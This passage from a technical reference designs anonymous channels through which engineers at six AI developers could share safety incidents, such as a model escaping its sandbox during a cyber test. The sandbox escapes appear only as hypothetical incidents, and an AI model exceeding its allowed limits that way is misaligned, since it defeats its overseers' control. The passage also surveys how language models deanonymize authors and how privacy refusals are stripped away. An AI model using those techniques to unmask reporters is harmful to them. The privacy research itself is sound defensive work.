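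The proof relies on the maximum delay. If no message takes more than two hours to arrive, an observer who sees one arrive at noon can rule out anyone who sent nothing between ten and noon. The reporter can therefore hide among all 300 engineers only if every one of them sends a message, real or empty, during those two hours.

Suppose the engineers together send one real message and *B* empty ones an hour, and each message is delayed by at most *L* hours. At most *L* × (1 + *B*) people can have sent something during that time. With no empty messages, it would take 300 hours, or more than 12 days, for all 300 engineers to have sent one. With 30 empty messages an hour, it would take nearly ten hours. If every engineer sends one message an hour, real or empty, one hour is enough. At the more realistic rate of three real reports a month and no empty messages, it would take more than eight years.

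As a rule of thumb, each person must send an average of at least one message during the delay. The messages also need a fixed schedule, because if engineers sent them at random times, averaging one an hour, only about 63% would send anything in a given hour.

Das and colleagues' result therefore depends on how busy the system is. Purdue University's *Anonymity Trilemma*, an explanation of the research, says that a service receiving a million messages in a millisecond can hide each one with almost no delay. The six developers' service would have hardly any real traffic, but its messages would be short. At 800 bytes each, roughly the size CoverDrop uses, 300 engineers sending one message an hour would produce less than 6 MB a day in total. That is far less data per member than sending cover messages to every other member separately, as the journalists' network does. Even a message every minute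 would use only about 1.2 MB per engineer per day, and keeping 300 computers running all day would be harder than handling that traffic.

Larger networks require more difficult compromises. Nym, a public mix network, adds only short delays, and *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026) concludes that these delays probably won't provide enough anonymity against the most sophisticated attacks.

Another approach nearly eliminates the delay but requires everyone to take part. In a dining cryptographers network, another of Chaum's inventions, each pair of members shares a secret bit. Suppose Ana and Ben share a 1, Ben and Carl share a 0, and Ana and Carl share a 1. Each member announces 0 if their two bits are the same and 1 if they differ, so Ana announces 0 and the other two announce 1. The number of 1s is always even, because each secret bit counts twice. To send a 1, Ben announces 0 instead of 1,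 which makes the number odd. Everyone learns that somebody sent a 1, but Ana cannot tell whether it was Ben or Carl. All three must announce a bit for every bit of the message, and if one drops out, the round fails.

In *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (2020), Das, Meiser and colleagues found that this kind of coordination can achieve better anonymity than their first theorem allowed. They then proved a stronger limit that covers every anonymous network they knew of. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) compares the first theorem with three other lower bounds and finds that the required overhead is considerably lower for systems designed to hide less.

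### Narrowing the field by who was online

A conversation can reveal its author even when each message has good anonymity. In an online-time intersection attack, an observer notes who was online when each message was sent and keeps as suspects only the people who were online every time. Suppose 300 engineers hold credentials and each is online half the time, independently of the others. Each message the reporter sends then rules out about half of the other engineers still under suspicion, so about 299/2ᵏ of them are left after *k* messages.

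| Messages | Innocent engineers left, on average | Chance that only the reporter is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | Practically none |
| 4 | 19 | Practically none |
| 6 | 4.7 | 1% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 12 | 0.07 | 93% |

Two engineers could easily exchange eight messages while working out why a model left its sandbox. If an employer already knows that the reporter is one of its 50 staff, fewer than one innocent colleague remains a suspect after six messages, on average.

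In practice, colleagues in one office are online at similar hours, so a message sent at eleven on a Tuesday morning eliminates few of them as possible senders, while one sent at three on a Sunday morning might leave only a handful. The sender is also harder to identify when people spend more time online. If everyone were online 90% of the time, it would take about 54 messages to reduce the innocent candidates to one.

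The attacker must know that the messages have the same author. Fresh credentials can hide this from an operator, but the peer knows which messages belong to the conversation. A dishonest peer could therefore carry out the attack if they obtained records of who was online. CoverDrop is less exposed because it assumes that the journalist is trustworthy, an assumption that engineers at rival companies cannot safely make about one another.

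Constant cover traffic stops this attack as long as everyone stays connected. If all 300 computers send a message every hour, each real message leaves when everyone is sending, so the observer cannot eliminate anybody. But laptops go to sleep and people go on holiday, and *Metadata-private Messaging without Coordination* (2025) warns that irregular online times expose users to intersection attacks over the long term. It suggests that a server collect notifications while users are offline, and that users contact the server on a fixed but less frequent schedule. A similar server could accept encrypted messages in advance and send them later, at times unrelated to when their authors were online.

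Another option is to hold messages back until enough people are online. Wolinsky, Syta and Ford developed this idea in *Hang with your buddies to resist intersection attacks* (2013). *Echomix* (2025), a newer design for anonymous messaging, cites their paper. If the reporter sends only when the same four colleagues are also online, the attack can never rule out those four as the sender. But on independent schedules, all five would be online together only one hour in 32. A group with similar working hours would wait less, but a message could be delayed for weeks if one of the five went on leave.

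None of these measures hides when the reporter reads and answers a message. If the reporter stops replying on 3 August and resumes on 17 August, a peer could pass those dates to the employer, which could compare them with its holiday calendar. Empty messages do not help, because the peer can tell which are real. The software could delay every reply by a random number of days, but a two-week silence would still be noticeable unless the delays were just as long.

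Sending fewer messages is safer. The Guardian's app prompts sources to include context in their first message so that journalists can judge it without several rounds of questions. Someone reporting a safety incident could likewise use the first message to explain what the model did and which fixes had failed.

### When the employer owns the laptop

Unlike an outside observer, the reporter's employer may manage the laptop, run the office network and keep records of who opened which files. Cover traffic can hide a message from anyone watching the network, but not from software that records the screen or the keyboard. Hugenroth and colleagues promise only limited protection on a phone fully compromised by malware that can do this. An employer can get the same access by installing monitoring software on its own laptops.

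Like Psst, other organisations that receive tips therefore tell people not to use their employer's equipment. Hush Line's tip page *Submit a message to Cybersecurity for the Muckrakers* warns against using work-issued devices or networks. The Intercept, a news site, advises people to use a personal computer on a network that isn't linked to them or their employer, such as a coffee shop's. Using such a network would have kept the Harvard student's Tor connection out of the university's records.

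For the six developers, following this advice would make cover traffic harder to maintain. Work laptops are easy to enrol and are online at similar hours, but the employer controls them. People have more privacy on their personal phones, but they switch them off, replace them or forget to install the software. A phone app that sent messages on a schedule would also face the restrictions that made Hugenroth and colleagues give up hourly sending.

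SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots*, published in September 2026, tells sources not to use chatbots or search engines linked to their identity while preparing to contact a newsroom. This matters especially at an AI company, where an engineer who asked the company's own chatbot to tidy up a report might leave the draft on the employer's servers, under the engineer's own login.

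Even if the engineer's phone holds no trace of the report, a record remains of how the engineer learned about the incident. CoverDrop's designers acknowledge in a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post, *CoverDrop*, that the set of possible whistleblowers for a given story is often quite small. If a developer employs 50 eligible engineers and only 12 of them opened the incident's log before the report appeared, its managers can investigate those 12 first, however many people were sending cover traffic.

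## Identifying the author from the report itself: small groups and language models

A peer has to read a report to help, so private matching and anonymous credentials cannot protect its content. Re-identification means working out who wrote a text, or whom a record describes, after the names have been removed.

Some reports contain a fact that only a few people knew, such as the name of a test server. Others combine details that are individually common. Many engineers run cyber tests, live in London or trained as biologists, but perhaps only one person at the six developers fits all three descriptions. The wording can also identify the author, because it may resemble other things the same person has written. A defence against one of these clues may not remove the others. Correcting a writer's habitual misspelling, for example, leaves the name of the test server in the report.

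### Health records and groups of k

In 1997 an insurance agency for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers a database of hospital visits. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* recounts that the agency had removed names, phone numbers and addresses but left each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and gender. The governor, William Weld, assured the public that the data protected patients' privacy. Latanya Sweeney, then a doctoral student at MIT, matched the database against a public voter list and identified the governor's records.

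In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) questions how much the voter list proved, because it left out unregistered people, one of whom could have shared the governor's details. But an attacker doesn't need a voter list if somebody has described the event elsewhere. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney matched newspaper stories about hospital visits in Washington State to "anonymous" health records 43% of the time. An incident reporter's employer could match the report against its internal incident log in the same way.

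Sweeney, in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality*, argued that each released record should fit many possible people. The rule known as k-anonymity makes this exact. The publisher lists the columns that an outsider might already know, and every combination of values in those columns must appear in at least *k* records. Suppose an incident exchange published these facts about six reporters:

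| Role | Years in the job | Told a manager first |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | 0–4 | Yes |
| Evaluation engineer | 0–4 | No |
| Evaluation engineer | 0–4 | Yes |
| Security engineer | 5–9 | No |
| Security engineer | 5–9 | No |
| Security engineer | 5–9 | No |

The table satisfies the rule for *k* = 3, since each combination of role and experience appears three times. Suppose a manager knows that Dana, a security engineer for seven years, is one of the six people in the table. The manager can't tell which row is hers, but learns that she went outside the company without telling a manager, because all three security engineers did. The manager would learn the same thing from thirty identical rows. Similarly, a report with ten possible authors reveals where the incident happened if all ten work for one developer.

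Later definitions also require some variety in the sensitive column. These definitions work for tables, but a prose report has no fixed columns, and nobody can list in advance every phrase that a reader might combine with other information to identify the author.

### What language models did in 2026

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI asked professionals how they used AI at work, with some identifying details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to discuss published work, and tested whether a language model with web search could find that work. The model found the right publication for six. Some were theses, which have one author and so identify the interviewee, while a joint paper narrows the candidates to its authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four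 minutes.

Li notified Anthropic the day after the interviews appeared. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, Anthropic had clarified its description of the dataset but had not withdrawn the dataset.

Nobody has confirmed those six identities, so the study has no reliable error rate. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran most of their tests on people whose identities they already knew. They took accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing the links and names, they tested whether language models could match the accounts to the LinkedIn pages. They also split the histories of Reddit users in two, by community or by date, and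 tried to match the halves.

Their results are measured by recall, the share of people whom the attack correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. An attacker can raise precision by answering only when confident, but this lowers recall.

| Study | Text to identify | Candidates | Recall | Precision | Recall of the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists' interviews | Anyone on the web | 25% | 6 of the 7 most confident matches | Not tested |
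| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists' interviews | Anyone on the web | 27% | 82% | Not tested |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles | Anyone on the web | 67% | 90% | Not tested |
| Lermen and colleagues | 987 LinkedIn profiles | About 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45.1% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Reddit users' comments on films | 9,781 accounts | 2.8% | 99% | 0% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 5,000 Reddit histories, split by a one-year gap | 10,000 accounts | About a third | 99% | Close to 0% |

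The older method compares structured facts, such as cities, employers and job titles. Researchers used it in the 2000s to identify people in anonymised Netflix ratings, but it barely worked on these accounts. A search of the open web cost $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues conclude that language models mainly lower the cost of what a skilled investigator could already do. They also acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people trying to hide.

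High precision in such a test doesn't mean that an employer could trust the same attack. In most of these tests, the right person was always among the candidates. An employer that gets hold of an anonymous report may not know whether one of its own staff wrote it. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the probability that the author is among the candidates. If the author is, the attack names the right person with probability *T* and a wrong one with probability *W*. If not, it still names somebody with probability *F*. If *T* is 45% and *W* and *F* are each 5%, then 90% of the names are right when the author is certainly on the staff. When the report is equally likely to come from any of six developers of the same size, π is one sixth, and only 60% of the names are right, while the other 40% are people who didn't write the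 report.

In the newest study, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the original attack to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived checking. This is much lower than 25% because most interviewees had not described a published project. To measure accuracy against known identities, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best model configurations each named the right person in 47% to 48% of these interviews. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% without web search, from what they had learned in training.

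### A short report from one of a few hundred engineers

An attacker may gain less than expected from having to search only 300 engineers rather than 89,000 accounts. Lermen and colleagues reached 68.3% recall at 90% precision with 1,000 candidates, and 55.2% with 89,000. On that trend, cutting the pool from 1,000 to 300 would raise recall by only three or four percentage points.

The amount of text matters much more. Among the Reddit film fans, the attack recognised 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both halves of their history and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten, again at 90% precision. A single incident report contains less text than a forum account, which can hold hundreds of comments. But the answers in Wen and Li's artificial interviews averaged about 800 words in total, and a detailed report could easily be that long.

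A peer who searches the web for an unpublished incident should usually find nothing. In Wen and Li's tests, even the best configuration got the person's name into the search results for only 53% of the interviews, though once the name appeared, the models chose it in 91% of cases. But the reporter's developer might publish its own account of the incident six months later, and the peer could then match it with the saved report. Li gives the same warning about interviewees whose papers were still under review.

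The reporter's employer has much better material for identifying them. The Information reported that OpenAI's security team gives leaked text to a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack messages and email, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The tool looks for files and channels that contain the same information and lists who could open them. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A tool like this needs only one fact in the report that few people had access to, so it can work even if the reporter has no public writing or recognisable style. The employer would still have to obtain the report, perhaps from a dishonest peer.

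Evidence on style comes from a similar kind of writing, anonymous peer reviews of research papers. *Herbert West* (Nanavati, Taylor and colleagues, 2011) describes a simple program trained on half of a set of reviews by 16 graduate students, averaging about 400 words each. The program identified the right author for 82% of the remaining reviews, using habits such as spelling "particularly" as "particularily". Technical prose by a small group of specialists can therefore be distinctive enough to identify its author, provided that the attacker has signed samples from everyone in the group.

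Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, gave a language model one anonymous review, with no signed samples, and had it search 147,367 reviews from ICLR, an AI conference, for others by the same person. The model's top five candidates included a correct match in 28% of tests, and its top 20 did in 44%. There were only 25 tests, from nine volunteers who checked the answers themselves, so 28% means seven successes. An attack of this kind would threaten the reporter mainly by linking the March report with the June one.

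*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in size. It used real conversations between programmers and AI coding assistants, and half of the conversations had 58 words or fewer. The attackers had earlier conversations from about 30 participants. For 50% to 75% of those participants, they correctly linked at least one later conversation to its author, while wrongly claiming to recognise no more than 10% of strangers. Random guessing reached 5% at most.

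A single report would be harder to attribute, because each programmer typically had several conversations and one correct link counted as success. The attack may also have relied more on people's projects than on their style, even though Pham and colleagues had removed file paths and project names. That would not reassure the reporter, because the employer wants to recognise their project. A developer that records what its engineers type into an internal coding assistant would have this kind of comparison text for nearly all of them.

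People who publish little may be safe for now from strangers who try to identify them with a language model. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 unpublished words. *Claude knows who you are* (2026), by a blogger with a small following, describes a similar result. The model failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, and Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports the same limit. These are informal trials by a few writers. In one of Piper's trials, the model wrongly named two other members of the private chat group where her friend had written the text. A similar wrong guess about an engineer's report could still lead an investigator to the right team.

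### Forms and rewriting

Model developers can train their systems to refuse such requests, but reporters can't rely on refusals. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, correct identifications fell from 75.1% to 21.6% on 143 interviews that at least one model had previously identified. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name under this instruction, it had already found the name. An attacker can also run a model with downloadable weights and leave out the instruction, so the protection has to come from the text of the report itself.

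A form with fixed choices removes writing style. It can also make facts less precise, and hospital data suggest how much this helps. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues matched 28.3% of the names in Maine news stories to a single hospital record each, and 34% in Vermont. After they redacted the records to a US health-privacy standard, combinations of the remaining details still matched 3.2% of the names in Maine and 10.6% in Vermont.

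The form therefore has to be short. Ten questions with four choices each have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so at three reports a month almost every report would be unique. Four yes-or-no questions have only 16 possible sets, so 36 reports a year would average about two per set. A peer could still learn whether a software flaw or a wrong setting let the model escape, and whether the fix had worked. But the peer could no longer see the order of events or a log, and the form would have no box for a failure nobody had foreseen.

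Rewriting a report changes its words but keeps its narrative. In *I Am No One* (2026), a model small enough to run on a laptop rewrote texts by ten authors. This lowered a program's score for recognising the authors (a combination of precision and recall) from 66 to 26 out of 100, whereas ordinary paraphrasing lowered it only to 53. However, rewriting barely reduced the success of Pham and colleagues' attack, probably because the attack compared the meaning of the conversations as well as their style.

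The six developers would have to build the same rewriting tool into every member's software rather than leave rewriting to those who feel at risk. Nanavati and colleagues disguised reviews by translating them into German and back. When they did this for every author, the accuracy of identifying authors fell from 82% to 62%, but the text became much harder to understand. When they did it for only one author, that person's reviews became trivial to recognise.

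Facts are harder to disguise than style, and removing them measurably reduces what readers can learn from the text. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of the Anthropic interviews that a model had linked to somebody, anonymized the text in several ways, and tried to re-identify the interviewees with three models. They also measured how many combinations of facts about the interviewees and their views a reader could still recover. Their own method, AURA, looks for details that could identify the particular interviewee, rewrites only those passages, and checks the result.

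| Treatment | Interviews re-identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions on what to preserve | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, with a brief instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| AURA, with a list of risks for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word changes at the strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

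AURA prevents most of the matches but loses about a quarter of the information. The measure counts all facts equally, though some matter more to an engineer. If "our internal package mirror" becomes "an internal service", the peer loses perhaps one fact in fifty, but that fact may explain how the model got out. Wen and Li also tried replacing true details with plausible false ones, which more than halved the models' success. In a safety report, a false detail could lead the peer to repair the wrong component.

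AURA performed about as well with models that a reporter could run locally. However, Li and colleagues used a separate model with web search to draw up each list of risks, so a reporter who copied their setup would send an unedited draft to an outside service. Using a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation, avoids that step. When the two local models rewrote 53 interviews using this list, the attackers re-identified 3 to 12 of them. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) reports that methods which repeatedly rewrite text against a simulated attacker tend to ruin its usefulness when they run on small local models.

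### Editing, delay and batching

A human editor could judge which details the peer needs, but has to look for more than names. Wen and Li had reviewers remove direct identifiers from their artificial interviews before the attacks, and the best models still identified nearly half. In a later test on the 143 interviews, software that masked names reduced the average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%. A small model trained on records of earlier attacks reduced it to 35.1% by deleting revealing phrases that made up 2.6% of the text.

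No known trial has measured how well an expert editor can keep incident reports anonymous. An editor would have to read the original, as NASA's analysts do, but could catch identifying details that the reporter had missed. Removing product names, version numbers and exact times would prevent peers from identifying the developer from those details, but would also prevent them from quickly checking whether their own systems contained the same faulty version.

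Delaying a report does little to prevent someone from identifying its author by writing style or subject. Lermen and colleagues still matched a third of Reddit users across a gap of a year, and Pham and colleagues found that older comparison text weakened their attack without defeating it. Waiting can help when the report contains facts that few people know at first. If the reporter writes after the developer has sent an internal review of the incident to 200 staff, any of them could have written the report. With a delay, the peer also can't tell when the incident happened from when the report arrives. But a warning that arrives two months late is of little use to a peer that is about to run the same test on its own model.

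If the exchange releases reports in monthly batches, a peer can't tell which came first or link one to a particular day. But a reader can still use the reports' content to sort a batch by author. Pham and colleagues grouped the programmers' anonymous conversations with a score of about 0.45 to 0.6 out of 1, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude baselines. An editor could hide what each person contributed by merging several reports into one summary, but then the peer couldn't tell which fix had worked for which failure. As in an escrow, a report of a rare failure might also wait years for another to merge with.

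These defences treat the report as a single document, but a peer who finds it useful will reply with questions. In several of the interviews that Li matched, no single answer identified the scientist, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out the remaining details one at a time. In Wen and Li's artificial interviews, more than half of the personal details revealed came out after the first answer. The reporter's software would therefore have to check each reply together with everything already sent. Even then, it could check the conversation only against public information and the reporter's own files, while the employer could compare it with everyone's messages.

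## A worked design for six AI developers, tested attack by attack

Six developers that wanted to connect their engineers would have to combine these tools, because none is enough alone. The design below is original to this reference, and nobody has built or tested it. It assumes 300 engineers, 50 at each developer, who together send about three real reports a month.

Each engineer keeps a small computer, called the box, plugged in at home. It stays online and runs only published software, and the employer does not control it. Two independent organisations act as issuers, and a token is valid only if both have signed it. Three other organisations each run one mix, and every message passes through all three. An operator runs a noticeboard and the mailboxes.

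### One report, from enrolment to conversation

1. Each developer gives the issuers the names of its 50 eligible engineers, and the issuers enrol them all on the same day. Every box then collects a month's blind RSA tokens at the same hour. The issuers know all 300 names but cannot recognise the tokens later. Enrolment tells the employer nothing about who means to report.
2. The reporter sees a model leave its sandbox and enters the label in the box. Every Monday morning, each box posts a list of ten entries under a new pseudonym. It scrambles its labels with that week's secret key and fills the empty places with random numbers. Anyone reading the noticeboard sees 300 lists of the same length.
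3. At noon on Monday, every box posts one query with a token. The reporter's query is the label, disguised with a fresh exponent, and the other boxes post random numbers that look the same. The operator sees 300 queries every week, whether or not any of them is real.
4. Every box applies its weekly key to every query and posts the results. The reporter's box removes its own exponent and finds the label on 23 lists. Twelve belong to engineers at another developer and 11 to the reporter's colleagues, but the box can't yet tell which are which. Nobody else learns that there was a match.
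5. The reporter's box writes to one of the 23 pseudonyms at random. The peer's box replies with another kind of token, which the issuers signed with a key reserved for the peer's developer. If that is also the reporter's developer, the reporter's box breaks off and tries another pseudonym. The reporter now knows where the peer works. The peer knows only that somebody at a different developer has the same label.
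6. The peer answers four yes-or-no questions about the failure, and then the reporter does. If the answers look useful, the reporter sends a written account, which the box has first rewritten and checked for revealing details. The peer learns whatever the account contains.
7. They continue through one-time mailboxes. Every box sends one packet an hour, real or empty, so the operator and the mixes see the same traffic when nobody is talking.

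The matching needs little bandwidth. Each answer takes 49 bytes with one of the larger elliptic curves in *RFC 9497*, the internet specification for OPRFs, so the 90,000 answers in a week total about 4.4 MB for the whole group.

A reporter waits an average of three and a half days for the weekly query at noon on Monday. Daily queries would cut the average wait to half a day, but a developer that directed all 50 of its engineers to submit queries could then ask about all 400 labels in eight days instead of eight weeks. Both schedules are too slow when a model is still attacking somebody's machines, so the engineer has to warn the victim by telephone or through the company.

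Step 5 protects peers less than it protects reporters. Answering narrows a peer's possible identity from 300 people to 50, and a dishonest member can use first contacts to find out which developers have seen a failure. But without this step, the reporter would have an 11 in 23 chance of writing to a colleague, who might tell their manager.

### Counting the people who could have written it

Suppose only two of the six developers have had a sandbox escape in a cyber test, and 12 engineers at each know about their own company's escape. The peer leaks the reporter's account to a stranger, and a copy also reaches the reporter's employer. The table shows how many people each reader thinks could still be the author after each clue, and the entropy in bits if all are equally likely.

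| Clue | Left for the stranger | Bits | Left for the employer | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid token | 300 | 8.2 | 12 | 3.6 |
| A label that two developers hold | 100 | 6.6 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Knowledge of the incident | 24 | 4.6 | 12 | 3.6 |
| The name of a tool that one developer uses | 12 | 3.6 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Online when the messages left | 6 | 2.6 | 6 | 2.6 |

The employer recognises its own incident and has a record of who opened the log, so it starts with the names of 12 people. The stranger needs four clues to narrow the group that far, and even then knows only its size.

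Cover traffic should prevent the last step, because all 300 boxes send a packet every hour. It would not hide a gap in the conversation while the reporter is on holiday, and writing style could still single out one of the remaining people.

If only two developers hold the label, a peer at the second developer can identify the reporter's company from the match alone.

Adding members would raise the first number in the table but none of the employer's numbers. Waiting until an internal review had reached all 50 eligible engineers would raise the employer's number from 12 to 50 (5.6 bits).

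### Labels that match too much or too little

A broader label would hide the reporter better, but fewer of the matches would be relevant. The category "capabilities of concern" in the companies' own exchange covers help with biological weapons as well as hacking, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Suppose 200 of the 300 engineers have seen something that fits the label. The reporter then has 199 matches, but only 12 of them have seen the same failure at another developer. The reporter would have to try about 15 matches on average to reach one of the 12, compared with about two under the narrower label "sandbox escape in a cyber test".

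A narrow label can reveal where a reporter works. If the vocabulary included "break-in at a company that hosts models", anyone who remembered the Hugging Face breach would know that a reporter who used that label probably worked there. The reporter would also have no peer at another company to find.

The developers could therefore merge any label that fewer than three of them are likely to hold into a broader one. They would have to guess which labels those are, because the design hides from everyone how many developers hold each label. The four questions in step 6 can cover the finer distinctions, since only one other person sees the answers.

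### Running the attacks

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's compliance staff pose as peers to catch its own engineers | Prevented | The reporter's box refuses peers from the same developer |
| A rival's compliance staff pose as peers to read reports | Made costly | Each can claim ten labels and must describe the failure first |
| A developer asks about all 400 labels through its 50 accounts | Made costly | It takes eight weeks, and pseudonyms change every week |
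| One issuer invents members | Prevented | Tokens need both issuers' signatures |
| Both issuers invent members | Detected | More than 300 queries appear in a week |
| The operator drops or delays queries | Detected | Every box looks for its own query on the noticeboard |
| The first mix cuts off suspects to see whether a conversation stops | Made costly | Large cuts are noticeable, but small ones look like household faults |
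| The issuers and the operator pool their records | Prevented | The tokens are blind, and everyone's traffic is alike |
| All three mixes pool their records | Untouched | Together they can trace every message |
| A peer gives the report to the reporter's employer | Untouched | The employer can read it and knows who saw the incident |

False peers are the hardest members to keep out, because compliance staff do work for the developer and only the developer can confirm who is an engineer. Twelve honest peers at other developers share the reporter's label, so one false peer who claims it has a 1 in 13 chance of receiving the first message. If a rival gives ten of its 50 places to compliance staff and all ten claim that label, the chance that one of them receives the message rises to 45%. With 40 places, the rival could claim every label in the vocabulary.

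Requiring the peer to describe the failure first helps, because somebody who has never seen a sandbox escape has to invent one, though a well-briefed compliance officer could probably do that. The rule also makes honest peers take the risk of disclosing first, and some will decline.

The weekly change of pseudonyms limits what a developer can learn by sweeping the vocabulary. In one week it can test 50 labels against the same 300 lists. The next week's answers come from new pseudonyms, so after eight weeks it knows how many engineers hold each label but can't easily assemble one person's list. Nobody would notice the sweep, because the 50 boxes post 50 queries a week anyway, using dummy queries to protect the reporter.

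They also make it hard to censor a report unnoticed. The operator can't tell a real query from an empty one, so to have an even chance of suppressing a particular report it must drop 150 of the week's 300 queries, and 150 boxes will detect the loss. Issuers can cheat a little more easily. If ten boxes are out of order one Monday, two dishonest issuers can post ten queries of their own without pushing the total above 300.

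To carry out its attack, the first mix, which sees home network addresses, needs the help of a dishonest peer and an employer with its list of 12 names. On an evening when a reply is due, the mix blocks six of the 12 boxes. If the reply arrives anyway, the reporter is one of the other six. Four such evenings can reduce 12 people to one. Six boxes that fail at once might attract attention, but the last rounds affect only one or two. Boxes could queue replies several days ahead, so blocking a box tonight would have no visible effect until later, but this slows the conversation.

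Two colluding developers can do much more damage than two colluding mixes. Two of the three mixes cannot trace a message even if they pool everything they have, because the third has shuffled it. But if the reporter's employer persuades a rival to lend it a credential, the employer's compliance officer appears in step 5 as a peer from another developer, and the box's refusal no longer helps. The two companies might well cooperate if both worried about leaks.

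### What the peer and the company lose

A token proves that an engineer is a member but doesn't prove that the report is true, so a rival could describe an imaginary failure and waste a month of the peer's team's time. The peer can check a report mainly by repeating the test on its own model, which works for a software flaw but less well for behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs. The peer can also ask questions through the mailbox, but only while the reporter is willing to answer, and each reply adds evidence about who the reporter is.

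Anonymity also prevents the company from finding out who gave away a trade secret. The limit of 512 usable bytes an hour offers some protection, because a 300-kilobyte document would take more than three weeks to send, and a terabyte of model weights more than 200,000 years. But one sentence can reveal a valuable secret, such as the setting that made a new training method work.

Competition law is a further difficulty. Companies that share under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement can show that they kept to its terms, but nobody could show that two anonymous engineers had discussed only safety and not, for example, a release date. A developer's lawyers could easily approve the four fixed questions in advance, but they might refuse to let staff join just because the free conversation afterwards is hard to approve.

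Sending a message to a peer also doesn't fulfill a duty to report. California's 15-day deadline still applies to the developer, even if its engineers have told engineers at other companies. A peer might learn of a serious incident that nobody has reported to the state, and be unable to tell the state which developer had it. The box could remind reporters to use the official channel, but it couldn't check whether they had.

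### Escrow, vouching and triage

Identity escrow, which ICIJ refused for the journalists' network, would restore most of the company's control. A fixed number of keyholders, say five out of seven, could together decrypt the name in a token. Of the three remedies, only this one could lead investigators to an engineer who sold a design to a competitor, and developers may insist on it before they join. Keyholders from outside the industry and in several countries would be harder to coerce than the developers themselves. Even so, everyone who had ever used the service would depend on the keyholders continuing to resist coercion, and on nobody finding a way to decrypt the record without them.

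With vouching, two colleagues who saw the incident would add their own tokens to the report. The peer would then know that a false report would require three members to lie, rather than one. Vouching needs no keyholder, but the reporter has to confide in two people. If each has a 5% chance of telling a manager, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. The employer's search also becomes easier, because a suspect picked at random from the 12 has a one in four chance of being involved, compared with one in 12 when the reporter acts alone.

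A human reviewer could read the written account before the peer does. The reviewer would see the text but not the reporter's name, and could ask the reporter questions through a mailbox, much as NASA's analysts telephone pilots. If the reviewer deleted the name of the tool, the stranger in the earlier count would face 24 candidates instead of 12. The reviewer could also keep an obvious trade secret or a remark about prices from reaching the peer. At three reports a month, the job would take a few days. But the reviewer could misjudge a detail, take a bribe or receive a subpoena for the text, and the review would delay every report.

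For this group, triage fixes more problems than vouching does and puts the reporter at less risk than escrow. But triage can't trace a thief, so a developer that worries most about theft could reasonably prefer escrow.

### An enclave as the operator

A secure enclave could replace much of this design. Members would send their encrypted lists and reports to one program inside it, which could reject attempts to test every label in the vocabulary. The program could also withhold a match until three developers held the label, so that a match between only two would not identify one of them.

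*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent precedent for secrecy between organisations, a pilot in which outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the private part of a safety benchmark. The evaluators did not want Google to see the prompts, in case they ended up in training data, and Google did not want to hand over the model. The prompts and the model both went into an enclave on Google's cloud. Each side checked a signed fingerprint of the software inside, and the program ran only after both had approved it.

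The arrangement relies on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not colluding. Google owned the model and was also the cloud provider, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. The evaluators could not inspect all the code, because rewriting Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI, the nonprofit that ran the test with the benchmark's makers, knowingly accepted this. The pilot is therefore good evidence that two wary organisations will agree to such a setup, but weaker evidence that the setup would withstand an attack, since the paper describes no attempt at one.

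A program that matches labels would be easier to inspect than one that runs a commercial model, because it is short and could be entirely public. If anyone can rebuild the software from its source and compare fingerprints, one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution. The developers should rent the machine from a cloud company that is not one of the six, though whoever rents it can still switch it off. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review rather than computing power. Six legal departments would probably take longer to agree than two.

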